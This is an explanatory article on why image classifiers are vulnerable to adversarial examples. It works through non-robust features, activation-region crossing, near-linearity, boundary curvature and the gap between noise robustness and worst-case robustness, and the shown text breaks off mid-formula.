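# Non-robust features and activation-region crossing as an explanation of adversarial examples

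## What is an adversarial example, and what does this explanation say about it?

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, within a small fixed limit, so that a trained classifier's output changes while the true label stays the same. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gives the standard illustration, a photograph whose pixel values were moved up or down by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can store. This changed the label that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave the photograph, though a person comparing the two pictures sees no difference.

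Adversarial examples are of practical interest because classifiers are now used in places where someone may want them to fail. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) mentions autonomous cars, face recognition and malware detection. Adversarial examples are also of theoretical interest. Classifiers do very well on ordinary inputs that they were not trained on, so they must have learned something about the classes, and it is puzzling that an invisible change to an input can make them misclassify it.

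Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that classifiers rely on non-robust features, which are patterns that predict the label but that a tiny change to the input can reverse. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, call this account widely accepted but argue that it leaves out some adversarial examples. A fuller version adds a mechanism inside the network, in which the attacker pushes the input along brittle directions until internal values cross thresholds that matter for the decision. Whether either version is true depends on how its terms are defined.

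### Scores, losses and budgets

A classifier turns an input x (for a picture, a long list of pixel values) into one score per class, and its answer is the class with the highest score. With two classes, +1 and −1, the sign of a single score gives the answer. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the answer changes. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to y. It is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9, and 4.6 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training adjusts the classifier's parameters to make the average loss small.

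The attacker adds a perturbation δ to the input x. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) states that the distance between the original and the altered input must be very small. The perturbation budget ε caps that distance, and its value is hard to interpret without knowing which norm measures the distance. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one input value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change.

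CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, illustrates the difference between the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms. Each picture has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values between 0 and 1. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 allows every value to change by up to 8 brightness steps out of 255 at the same time, and changing them all by 8 steps gives a Euclidean (ℓ2) length of about 1.74. An ℓ2 limit of 0.5, which Ilyas and colleagues use for this dataset, allows a change of about 2.3 steps in every value, or of half the full range in a single value. Both norms only roughly approximate what a person would notice. Mądry and colleagues use ℓ∞ and leave better measures of perceptual similarity to later research.

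How much harm a budget allows depends on who picks the perturbation. The worst-case loss is

E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y) ],

where L is the loss and E the average over the data: for each input the attacker takes the most harmful δ available. The average-case loss puts a random draw in place of the maximum, with δ coming from a stated distribution of the same size. A classifier can have a low average-case loss and a very high worst-case loss at the same ε.

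A gradient-based attack computes how the loss responds to each input value and changes the values in the direction that raises the loss. The fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues does this in one step of size ε. Projected gradient descent takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings the total change to the input back within the allowed limit.

Adversarial training uses such an attack during training. Each step searches for perturbations that raise the loss, then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs, so the network is trained to reduce its worst-case loss instead of its ordinary loss. Ilyas and colleagues report that an ordinarily trained network correctly classified 95.25% of unperturbed CIFAR-10 test images and 0.0% under attack with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Their adversarially trained network correctly classified 90.83% of unperturbed images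 and 70.90% under the same attack.

### From blind spots to features

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named adversarial examples. They found them in deep networks by numerical optimisation, and noticed that one altered picture often misled several networks with different architectures or training data. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, had used gradients to evade support vector machines and neural networks. Early explanations blamed extreme nonlinearity and overfitting, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they behave too linearly. None of these accounts linked the vulnerability to anything that helps the classifier. Later papers developed that link gradually. Jo and Bengio (2017), in *Measuring the tendency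 of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities*, filtered the frequencies in pictures to change the surface statistics while keeping the objects recognisable, and found that performance differed by up to 28% across the resulting test sets. Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, showed that networks are most vulnerable along the same directions in image space that they use to classify. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, distinguished robust from non-robust features in an artificial task. In 2019 Ilyas and colleagues argued that this distinction also applies to real image data, using experiments in which classifiers learned from perturbed and relabelled pictures.

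### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature very broadly, as any function f that turns an input into a number. How furry a picture looks would count, if one could write the function down. They shift and scale every feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the data. A feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ > 0, if

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ.

The product y·f(x) is positive when the feature points to the correct label, so ρ measures how well it predicts. The feature is γ-robustly useful, for some γ > 0, if

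E[ inf over δ in Δ(x) of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ.

Here Δ(x) is the set of allowed perturbations, and the infimum is the lowest value of y·f(x + δ) that the attacker can force for that input. A useful, non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but is not γ-robustly useful for any γ ≥ 0, so the attacker can make its correlation with the label negative using only allowed perturbations.

These formulas cover two classes. For more than two, Crawford and colleagues let a feature return one number per class, and *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) counts a feature as non-robust if the perturbation leaves it correlated with some other class.

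The artificial task of Tsipras and colleagues is a good worked example. The label is +1 or −1 with equal chance. The first input value equals the label 95% of the time and its opposite otherwise. The remaining d input values are weak, each equal to η times the label plus random noise with standard deviation 1. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the sign of a single weak value matches the label only about 51% of the time. Averaging all 10,000 reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 0.01, so the sign of the average matches the label about 99.9% of the time. After scaling, the average has a usefulness of 0.95, slightly better than the 0.90 of the first input value.

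An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06 can shift every weak value by 0.06 towards the wrong label. This shift is small compared with noise of size 1, but it is twice η, so each weak value now centres on −0.03 times the label. The average then points to the wrong class about 99.9% of the time, and its usefulness under attack is −0.95. The first input value, which is +1 or −1, barely changes, and its usefulness drops only from 0.90 to 0.84. The average is therefore a non-robust feature and the first value a robust one, although the average is the better predictor without an attack. The direction in which all the weak values shift together is a non-robust direction, because a change along it, within the budget, moves a non-robust feature enough to affect the prediction.

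For features that are weighted sums of the input values, Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, worked out a formula that gives these numbers directly. Let a be the list of weights, and let the data have mean zero. Then

usefulness under attack = E[ y·f(x) ] − ε · ‖a‖\* / ‖a‖Σ.

The denominator ‖a‖Σ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over the data. The numerator ‖a‖\* is the most that a perturbation of size 1 can move the sum, which for an ℓ∞ budget is the sum of the absolute weights. The ratio is about 31.6 for the average of the weak values, and 0.95 − 0.06 × 31.6 is about −0.95. For the first input value, the ratio is 1. Robustness depends on both the feature and the budget. The average of the weak values is still robustly useful at ε = 0.02, but not at ε = 0.03.

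Goh found a flaw in the formal definition of a useful non-robust feature. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a non-robust, useless one can meet the definition, even though the predictive part of the mixture is robust. Ilyas and colleagues accept this, but reply that such mixtures could not have produced the results of their relabelling experiments, so the experiments support a stronger claim than the definitions express. When they wrote, there was still no definition that excluded the mixtures.

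### Units, patterns and regions

The features of a deep network are values that it computes on the way to its scores. In a network of rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each hidden unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it and adds a constant to get its pre-activation, z. It then outputs its activation, max(0, z). The unit is on and outputs z if z is positive; otherwise it is off and outputs zero, so its switching point is z = 0. *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) uses the distance to that point as a measure of how close a network is to changing its behaviour. An input lies deep inside a region where no unit switches if all its pre-activations are far from zero, and near the edge if some are close to zero.

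The activation pattern of an input is a list with a 1 for each unit that is on and a 0 for each unit that is off, following the notation in *Constraining the outputs of ReLU neural networks* (Alexandr and Montúfar, 2025). All inputs with the same pattern form an activation region. Within a region, each unit either passes its value along for every input or blocks it for every input, so the network computes a single affine map (a linear function plus a constant). A region crossing is an input change that switches at least one unit on or off.

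Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that activation regions are convex and described their walls. The walls of first-layer units are flat. Those of deeper units are flat inside each region of the earlier layers and can bend only where they meet an earlier unit's wall. Even small networks have many regions. For networks trained on handwritten digits, the number of regions in a plane through two training images and the origin stayed near half the square of the number of units, or about 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. Hanin and Rolnick also warn against confusing activation regions with linear regions, on which the network computes a single linear formula. If an entire layer is off, many activation regions merge into one linear region, and an input can cross between those activation regions without changing the output.

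Features and units meet in the next-to-last layer. In the framework of Ilyas and colleagues a two-class classifier computes

b + the sum over its features of w·f(x),

where b is a constant and w is the weight of each feature, and answers with the sign of the total. For a deep network they take the features to be the activations in the next-to-last layer, because the final step is a linear classifier on top of them. The product w·f(x) is the feature's vote.

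### The chain of claims

Put together, the explanation makes five claims.

1. The data hold patterns that predict the label and that a perturbation within the budget can reverse.
2. Ordinary training produces a classifier that relies on these patterns.
3. A small, well-chosen input change moves the activations that carry them.
4. Some of these activations cross a threshold.
5. The classifier's answer changes as a result.

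Evidence for one of these claims doesn't necessarily support the next. A dataset could be full of brittle patterns that a particular network ignores, and a network could rely heavily on such patterns yet change its answer without switching any hidden unit. The thesis of Ilyas and colleagues is mostly about claims 1 and 2, and claim 5 follows once the attacker has reversed the contributions of enough features. Their framework lets a feature f be any function and has no switching units. Its only threshold is the sign of the features' total contribution. Region crossing is therefore an addition to their account and needs separate evidence.

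Even if the full chain held, it would not have to explain every adversarial example. Ilyas and colleagues state in a footnote that adversarial vulnerability may also arise from other causes. Crawford and colleagues use the term "adversarial bug" for an adversarial example that exploits a blind spot in one particular set of trained weights, without adding or removing any predictive pattern of the data. Claim 5 holds for a bug, but claim 1 is irrelevant to it.

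### Three thresholds

Claim 4 is the vaguest of the five, because "a threshold" can mean at least three things. It can mean a unit's switching point, where its pre-activation passes zero. It can also mean the value at which a feature's contribution to the classification changes sign. The definitions centre every feature on its mean, so this happens when the activation passes its average over the data, and the unit may be well above its switching point at that moment. Finally, it can mean the decision boundary, where the sum of all contributions plus the constant changes sign.

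A network small enough to check by hand shows the difference between them. Suppose one input value x feeds a single ReLU unit whose pre-activation is x. The unit's average activation over the data is 2, and its weight is 1 with no rescaling, so its vote is its activation minus 2. The constant is +1.

| Input x | Unit | Activation | Vote | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | on | 3 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
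| 1.5 | on | 1.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +1 |
| 0.5 | on | 0.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −1 |
| −0.5 | off | 0 | −2 | −1 | −1 |

The vote reverses at x = 2, the answer changes at x = 1 and the unit switches at x = 0. Moving x from 3 to 1.5 reverses only the vote. Moving it from 1.5 to 0.5 changes the answer within a single activation region. Moving it from 0.5 to −0.5 crosses into another region without changing the answer.

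In large networks too, an input can cross into a different activation region without changing the network's answer. *Hidden Activations are not Enough I* (2026), a study of how much a network's activations reveal about its computation, describes a test of this on three large networks.

The experimenters took the affine map that applies in the image's own region and solved for a perturbation that would change the network's answer if the same map still applied after the perturbation. They ran this test 54 times, on ResNet-152, DenseNet-121 and GoogLeNet. Every perturbation moved the image into a region with a different affine map, and the answer never changed. The perturbations were far larger than any standard limit, so the test is a poor guide to ordinary attacks, but it does show that an input change can switch many units without changing the answer.

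An attack can also change a network's answer without switching any unit. *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), a work on recovering a network's secret weights from its answers, distinguishes activation boundaries, where exactly one unit switches, from the decision boundary, which is flat within each region. If the decision boundary is closer to an input than any activation boundary is, the attacker can reach the other class without leaving the region. A classifier with no hidden units has no activation boundaries to cross, yet it can still be attacked. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked a logistic regression model that told handwritten threes from sevens, and its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%.

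## Why does a chosen perturbation fool a classifier that random noise does not?

Goodfellow and colleagues fooled their logistic regression model without changing any pixel by more than a quarter of its range. The model computes one weighted sum of its inputs, so its failure must come from how that sum responds to many small changes at once. The same arithmetic supports the third claim in the chain, that a small, well-chosen input change moves the activations that carry a pattern.

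### One unit and many small shifts

A linear unit with weights w₁, …, wₙ and a constant b computes z = w·x + b. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes z by

w·δ = w₁δ₁ + w₂δ₂ + … + wₙδₙ.

Under an ℓ∞ budget the attacker can set each δᵢ anywhere between −ε and +ε. To push z down as far as possible, the attacker subtracts ε from every input value with a positive weight and adds ε to every input value with a negative weight. Every term is then negative, nothing cancels, and z falls by

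ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = ε‖w‖₁.

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input value goes up or down by ε. The shifts average out to zero. Because the tosses are independent, their variances add, and the change in z has a standard deviation of

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²) = ε‖w‖₂.

A unit that reads a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 inputs. If every weight is +0.01 or −0.01 and ε is 8/255, the attacker shifts z by 8/255 × 30.72, or about 0.96. The random shift has a standard deviation of 8/255 × 0.554, or about 0.017. The attacker's shift is √3072, or about 55, times that standard deviation. Both perturbations change every value by 8 brightness steps, so they have the same Euclidean length and differ only in their pattern of signs.

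If the sign of z decides between two classes and a picture has a score of 0.5, the attacker moves the score to about −0.46, which changes the answer. Five brightness steps per value would have been enough. Random noise would need to shift the score by almost 29 standard deviations to change the answer. At least 2,333 of the 3,072 coin tosses would have to lower the score, whereas the usual number is 1,536, give or take 28. The probability of that is below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹.

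The ratio of the shift caused by a chosen perturbation to the shift caused by random noise grows with the square root of the number of inputs, so it is larger for larger images. Photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, often enter a network as 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. That is 49 times as many as in CIFAR-10, so the ratio is seven times as large. The size of each shift depends on whether the weights stay the same size as the number of inputs grows.

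| | 3,072 inputs, weights ±0.01 | 150,528 inputs, weights ±0.01 | 150,528 inputs, weights ±0.0014 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen shift | 0.96 | 47 | 6.7 |
| Standard deviation of random shift | 0.017 | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| Ratio | 55 | 388 | 388 |

These ratios assume weights of equal size. In general, ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂ ranges from 1, when only one weight is non-zero, to √n, so the gap is larger when more inputs have substantial weights. If the perturbation's ℓ2 norm is limited instead, the ratio is about √n for any weights, because the best perturbation of length r shifts z by r‖w‖₂ and a random one typically shifts it by about r‖w‖₂/√n.

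The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses this calculation to attack a linear classifier with score w·x. The attacker changes every input value by 2|w·x|/‖w‖₁, each in the direction that pushes the score toward the opposite sign, and the score becomes −w·x. For the picture with a score of 0.5, that takes about 8.3 brightness steps per value. The changed input is an adversarial example only if its true label stays the same. When the rule that determines the true labels is also linear, adversarial examples exist if the input has a larger margin under that rule than under the classifier.

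### Deep networks that behave almost linearly

Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks fail for the same reason. With n inputs and an average absolute weight of m, the largest shift in a linear model's output is εmn, which grows with n although no single input changes by more than ε. They compared this to steganography, the hiding of messages in pictures, because a linear model responds to the signal that best matches its weights, even when other signals in the input are much stronger. Deep networks are not linear, but engineers design them to be nearly linear because that makes them easier to train. ReLU networks are affine within each activation region, and engineers tune networks with smoother units so that the units stay mostly in the range where they respond almost linearly.

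If a network is close to linear along the attacker's path, a single step based on one gradient should cause many misclassifications. On MNIST, the standard handwritten-digit dataset, the fast gradient sign method with ε = 0.25 gave a maxout network (whose units output the largest of several weighted sums) an error rate of 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. On a rescaled version of CIFAR-10, a step of 0.1 gave a convolutional maxout network an error rate of 87.15%.

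Goodfellow and colleagues also moved one digit image along the attack direction by varying ε. The class scores changed in nearly straight segments, and the classifier was wrong over a long, continuous range of ε. The attacker therefore needs roughly the right direction and a large enough step, not a particular point.

On this account, training on random noise should be a poor defence, because the noise hardly changes the sums that determine the classification. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this with maxout networks. After training with a random change of +ε or −ε at every pixel, the error rate under the fast gradient sign attack was still 86.2%. With changes drawn uniformly between −ε and +ε, it was 90.4%. Training on perturbations from the attack itself reduced it to 17.9%. Averaging twelve networks did not help much either. The ensemble misclassified 91.1% of digits under an attack designed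 for all twelve networks and 87.9% under an attack designed for only one of them.

For comparison, "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports an attack on a radial basis function network, whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored point. The network misclassified 55.4% of the attacked digits, but with an average confidence of 1.2%. These networks generalise poorly, so they are not a practical alternative, but the result supports the idea that confident errors on attacked inputs come from units whose response keeps changing in proportion to the input, even far from the data.

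### Growth with the size of the picture

*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues, 2018) showed that vulnerability grows with the square root of the number of inputs n, not in proportion to n as the estimate εmn suggests. Standard practice gives a unit's initial weights a variance inversely proportional to its number of inputs, so that signals keep the same size from layer to layer. A typical weight therefore shrinks as 1/√n, and the largest shift grows as n/√n = √n. The last column of the table above follows this rule.

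For a deep network, the gradient of the loss takes the place of the weights. To a first approximation, the best ℓ∞ perturbation raises the loss by ε times the gradient's ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of its entries. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that at initialisation, before training, this norm grows as the square root of the input dimension. The result holds for fully connected and convolutional ReLU networks, almost regardless of how their layers are arranged. The proof assumes that the ReLUs block half of their inputs independently of the weights, and it does not cover residual networks, which have connections that skip layers.

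Training removes the randomness that the proof relies on, so the prediction was also tested on trained networks. CIFAR-10 pictures were enlarged from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and networks with the same number of parameters were trained at every size. The gradient norm still grew with the square root of the input dimension and the networks became more vulnerable, while accuracy on unperturbed pictures did not depend on size. Adversarial training reduced this growth and, when strong enough, removed it, but by then accuracy had begun to fall.

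Patterns in the data cannot easily explain this result. The copies of a pixel are always identical in the enlarged pictures, so no predictive pattern can depend on differences between them. The extra vulnerability must come from the network. The proof also supports this, because it applies to a network at initialisation, which has not learned any patterns. A trained network's most sensitive directions may still carry useful features, but the two results show that high sensitivity does not require such features.

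The first-order approximation held up well. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with several defences at many strengths, and vulnerability followed the average gradient norm almost exactly, whichever defence they used. However, the attacks were small, and a straight-line approximation is more reliable over short distances. This test allowed changes of 0.5% of the pixel range and the test of picture size allowed only 0.08%, while the common limit of 8/255 is 3.1%.

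### Curved decision boundaries

The shape of the decision boundary matters over longer distances. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) compared the smallest ℓ2 norm a perturbation needs to change the classifier's answer in three settings.

- In the adversarial setting every direction is allowed. The shortest successful perturbation has length r, the distance from the input to the boundary.
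- In the random setting the perturbation must follow a single direction drawn at random.
- In the semi-random setting the attacker chooses the best perturbation within a random subspace that has m of the input's d dimensions.

If the boundary is flat, only the part of a perturbation that points straight at it brings the input closer. Let r be the distance from the input to the boundary. A random direction in d dimensions typically has a component of about 1/√d along any given line, so random noise has to be about √d times as long as r to cross the boundary. For an ImageNet photograph, that is almost 400 times r. The best direction in a random m-dimensional subspace has a component of about √(m/d), so the required length is about √(d/m) × r. An attacker who controls a random 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as r.

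Fawzi and colleagues proved that the same laws hold, up to constant factors, for a curved boundary that does not bend too sharply. They measure the bending by the radius of the largest ball that can touch the boundary from either side without crossing it, at the point where that ball is smallest. For a random 1% of the dimensions, the radius must be at least about 500r. For a single random direction in CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, it must exceed 15,000r. This requirement is demanding, but it applies only to the boundary between two classes at a time, not to the corners where several classes meet.

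To test the laws, they measured perturbations for LeNet, a small early convolutional network, on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and for two larger networks, VGG-F and VGG-19, on ImageNet. For subspaces with between 1% and 100% of the input space's dimensions, the perturbations were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times as long as predicted. Because they could not measure curvature directly in so many dimensions, they plotted two-dimensional slices of the boundaries, which looked almost flat except where boundaries between different pairs of classes met. The averages are strong evidence for the semi-random law, but they do not cover a single random direction, for which the curvature condition is hardest to meet and the constants in the theorem are loosest.

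An attacker can fool a classifier even when perturbations are restricted to a small subspace. Fawzi and colleagues allowed only combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", shifted and resized at random. These combinations formed a subspace with less than half a percent of the image's dimensions. Adding a faint pattern of the words, invisible in the final image, changed a network's answer from "potflower" to "pineapple".

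### Accurate, stable in noise and easy to attack

A tester who suspects a hidden weakness might draw thousands of noise samples in the hope that one of them crosses the boundary. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, calculated how likely this is to work. Suppose a flat boundary lies at a Euclidean distance r from the input, and the tester draws perturbations uniformly from a ball of radius R, with R at least as large as r. The probability that a sample crosses the boundary is at most

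½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

With 3,072 inputs, this is less than 10⁻²⁷ for a ball five times as wide as the distance r, and about 1 in 10 million for a ball ten times as wide. The number of samples the tester would need grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

A simple model shows how a classifier can be accurate and stable under random noise, yet extremely fragile to chosen perturbations. Sutton and colleagues drew points for each of two classes uniformly from a ball of radius 1. In 3,072 dimensions, nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. By their formula, if the two centres are 0.1 apart, a flat boundary halfway between them classifies at least 98.9% of points correctly. Typical points lie only about 0.05 from that boundary, so a tiny chosen perturbation moves them across. In the team's simulations, random perturbations of length up to 2.5 rarely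 did so once the number of dimensions was high.

The small gap between typical points and the boundary hides the weakness from random noise tests. Sutton and colleagues built a second model from two half-balls with their flat faces towards each other. When the faces touched, the probability that random noise changed the answer did not fall to zero as they added dimensions. With any fixed gap, it fell exponentially. A classifier with a positive margin can therefore pass a noise test that a classifier with no margin would fail, although chosen perturbations easily fool both.

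They then tested real networks, starting with ones trained to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. They searched for a small successful attack on each picture and, where they found one, applied 2,000 random perturbations to the same picture. In the median pair, the attack succeeded on 90% of test pictures. Among those pictures, random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack changed the answer in 0.17% of cases, rising to 2.6% at up to five times the length and 41% at up to ten times. For two ImageNet networks, ResNet50 and VGG19, attacks succeeded on 94% and 97% of pictures, while random perturbations up to ten times as long changed the answer in 2.5% and 1.4% of those pictures.

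If the boundary were flat, each sample would have a 1 in 10 million chance of changing the answer, so 2,000 samples should change it for about 0.02% of pictures, far below the figure of 41%. Either the attack missed errors closer to the picture, or the boundaries bend towards the picture in some directions. The flat-boundary model explains why noise is so much weaker than an attack of the same length, but it is not accurate enough to predict when large noise starts to cause errors.

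### From errors in noise to adversarial examples

Noise that is large enough does cause errors, and their frequency can help to predict how close the nearest adversarial example is. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, added Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. Let μ be the share of noisy copies that the classifier gets wrong. If the boundary is flat, the distance from the clean picture to the nearest error is

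−σ · Φ⁻¹(μ),

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. It is about −2.33 for a probability of 1%.

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away from the clean image. In three dimensions, a typical noise sample is about 0.17 long, which is less than the distance to the nearest error. In the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10, the typical length is 5.54, more than 20 times the distance to the nearest error. A network that classifies 99% of very noisy images correctly can therefore have an adversarial example very close to the clean image, even if its decision boundary has no unusual shape.

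Ford and colleagues tested this prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test picture, they found the noise level that gave a 1% error rate, then searched for the nearest error with projected gradient descent. For most pictures, the distance to that error was close to the prediction for a flat boundary. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors further away than predicted. The agreement is looser for individual pictures. For one ImageNet photograph, the formula predicted an error of a particular class at a distance of 0.246, and an attack aimed at that class found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the predicted distance.

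For a boundary of any shape, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least half of all noisy copies lie within −σ · Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, provided that the error rate μ on those copies is below one half. No boundary with the same error rate keeps errors farther away than a flat one does. The theorem bounds the distance from the noisy copies, not from the clean picture, which matters when comparing it with proofs that adversarial examples are unavoidable.

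If errors in noise and adversarial examples come from the same boundary, a method that moves the boundary farther from the inputs should reduce both. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training lowered error rates in Gaussian noise, and that training on Gaussian noise made networks moderately more robust to attacks. Several published defences for ImageNet did not improve performance in noise. Other researchers had already shown that these defences obstruct the attacker's gradients without moving the boundary.

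The benefit from training on noise seems to conflict with the negative results of Goodfellow and colleagues. Sutton and colleagues also found that training with large random perturbations barely reduced vulnerability and greatly lowered accuracy. The findings are compatible if noise training moves the boundary outwards but leaves it close enough for an attacker to cross. Training on noise is also hard to get right. One CIFAR-10 network trained by Ford and colleagues reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training pictures but only 77.5% on noisy test ones.

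The link does not always hold. An adversarially trained MNIST network became more robust to small perturbations without getting better at classifying noisy digits. Ford and colleagues attribute this to a decision boundary that is far from flat. Corruptions other than noise follow different patterns. On CIFAR-10 images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained network was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one.

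### When average-case and worst-case robustness diverge

Even a single linear unit can become more robust to a chosen perturbation while becoming less robust to random noise. The earlier unit had 3,072 weights of size 0.01. If we replace it with a unit that has a hundred weights of size 0.1 and all others zero, the chosen shift at ε = 8/255 falls from 0.96 to 0.31, but the standard deviation of the random shift rises from 0.017 to 0.031.

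*Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) reports a similar divergence in deep networks. The average-case test uses natural corruptions such as blur, fog and noise. These are much larger than adversarial perturbations, so, unlike the linear example, the comparison does not hold the size of the change fixed.

Leavitt and Morcos varied class selectivity, a measure of how strongly a hidden unit prefers one class. For each unit they took its average activation for its favourite class, μ_max, and its average activation for all other classes, μ_rest, and computed

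(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest).

Selectivity is 0 for a unit that responds equally to every class and 1 for a unit that responds to only one. Adding a multiple of a network's average selectivity to the training loss can make the network more or less selective.

Reducing selectivity in an 18-layer residual network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, raised its average accuracy on corrupted images from 13.5% to 17%, but made it more vulnerable to the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent. Leavitt and Morcos obtained similar results with a deeper network and with CIFAR-10, although the ordering was less consistent on CIFAR-10.

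Gradients showed that the outputs of less selective networks responded more strongly to small input changes and that their units were more uniformly easy to perturb, which suggests that an attacker can move many units at once. In highly selective networks, a unit's sensitivity varied more from picture to picture, so a perturbation probably had fewer reliable targets. Robustness also seems to affect selectivity, since adversarial training made networks more selective, while AugMix, a training method that mixes altered versions of each picture, made them less selective.

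The opposite trends mean that a good score on corrupted pictures is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker. They are consistent with the results of Ford and colleagues, who studied mainly Gaussian noise and found that fog and contrast behave differently. Leavitt and Morcos tested only convolutional networks on image classification, and they caution against generalising further.

### Between the average and the worst case

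The average-case loss can hide a rare but severe failure, while a single harmful perturbation determines the worst-case loss, however unlikely that perturbation is. Probabilistic robustness is a measure between the two. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, call a classifier robust at an input if it answers correctly for all but a small share ρ of the perturbations in the allowed set. The share depends on a stated distribution, such as a uniform one. An input counts as an error if

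P[ h(x + δ) ≠ y ] > ρ,

where h is the classifier and the probability is over random perturbations δ.

For losses that take more than two values, Robey and colleagues replace the maximum over perturbations with the lowest level that the loss exceeds on no more than a share ρ of them. With ρ = 0.01, the loss can be arbitrarily high on 1% of perturbations without affecting the measure. As ρ falls to zero, the measure approaches the worst case, except that it still ignores any set of perturbations with zero probability. Earlier measures interpolated between the average and worst case by giving high losses extra weight, but Robey and colleagues object that these are difficult to optimise and that their settings have no clear meaning in terms of robustness.

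They tolerate some failures because a few rare perturbations may account for most of the drawbacks of adversarial training. They proved that, in high-dimensional settings they analyse, a probabilistically robust classifier can be as accurate on unperturbed inputs as the best possible classifier. They also proved that training one requires no more data than ordinary learning, whereas learning to resist every perturbation can require arbitrarily more. On CIFAR-10, their training method beat all the alternatives by six percentage points when tested for robustness to 99% of the points in an ℓ∞ neighbourhood.

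Some inputs are ambiguous, so even an ideal classifier makes errors. In one relabelling project, human annotators gave uncertain labels to more than a third of CIFAR-10 pictures. *How Does Bayes Error Limit Probabilistic Robust Accuracy* (Zhang and Sun, 2024) proves that this ambiguity limits probabilistic robust accuracy, but less severely than it limits robustness to every perturbation, and that the highest achievable accuracy rises as the tolerance grows. The best classifier gives each input the most common answer among its neighbours, so voting over nearby points always improves probabilistic robust accuracy.

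They also proved that, for the best classifier, every probabilistically robust input resists all perturbations within some smaller neighbourhood. The size of that neighbourhood matters for security, and the linear unit with 3,072 equal weights gives an idea of how small it can be. An input that just meets a 1% tolerance for random-sign noise of 8/255 has a margin of about 2.33 × 0.017, or 0.04, which an attacker can overcome by changing each value by about a third of one brightness step. The picture with a score of 0.5 meets any practical tolerance, since noise changes the unit's answer with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁷⁹, but an attacker still needs to change each value by only five brightness steps.

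## Do adversarial perturbations switch hidden units on or off, and is that what causes the error?

The linear unit in these calculations has no switching point, so an attacker changes its answer by pushing a weighted sum past zero. Hidden ReLU units do have switching points, and according to the fourth claim in the chain, an attack pushes activations across a threshold. If "threshold" means the switching point, a program can easily check the claim for any one input by listing the units that are on before and after the attack. It is harder to find out whether the switching caused the answer to change.

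### Distance to a switching surface

Take a ReLU network with two hidden layers and one particular input. Let D₁ be a diagonal matrix with the first hidden layer's activation pattern (1 for on, 0 for off) on its diagonal, and let D₂ be the same for the second layer. Multiplying a layer's pre-activations by its matrix has the same effect as applying the ReLUs. Near that input, as Pérez-Corral, Fernández-Hernández and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Change Hypothesis*, show for any number of layers, the network computes f(x) = Kx + c, with

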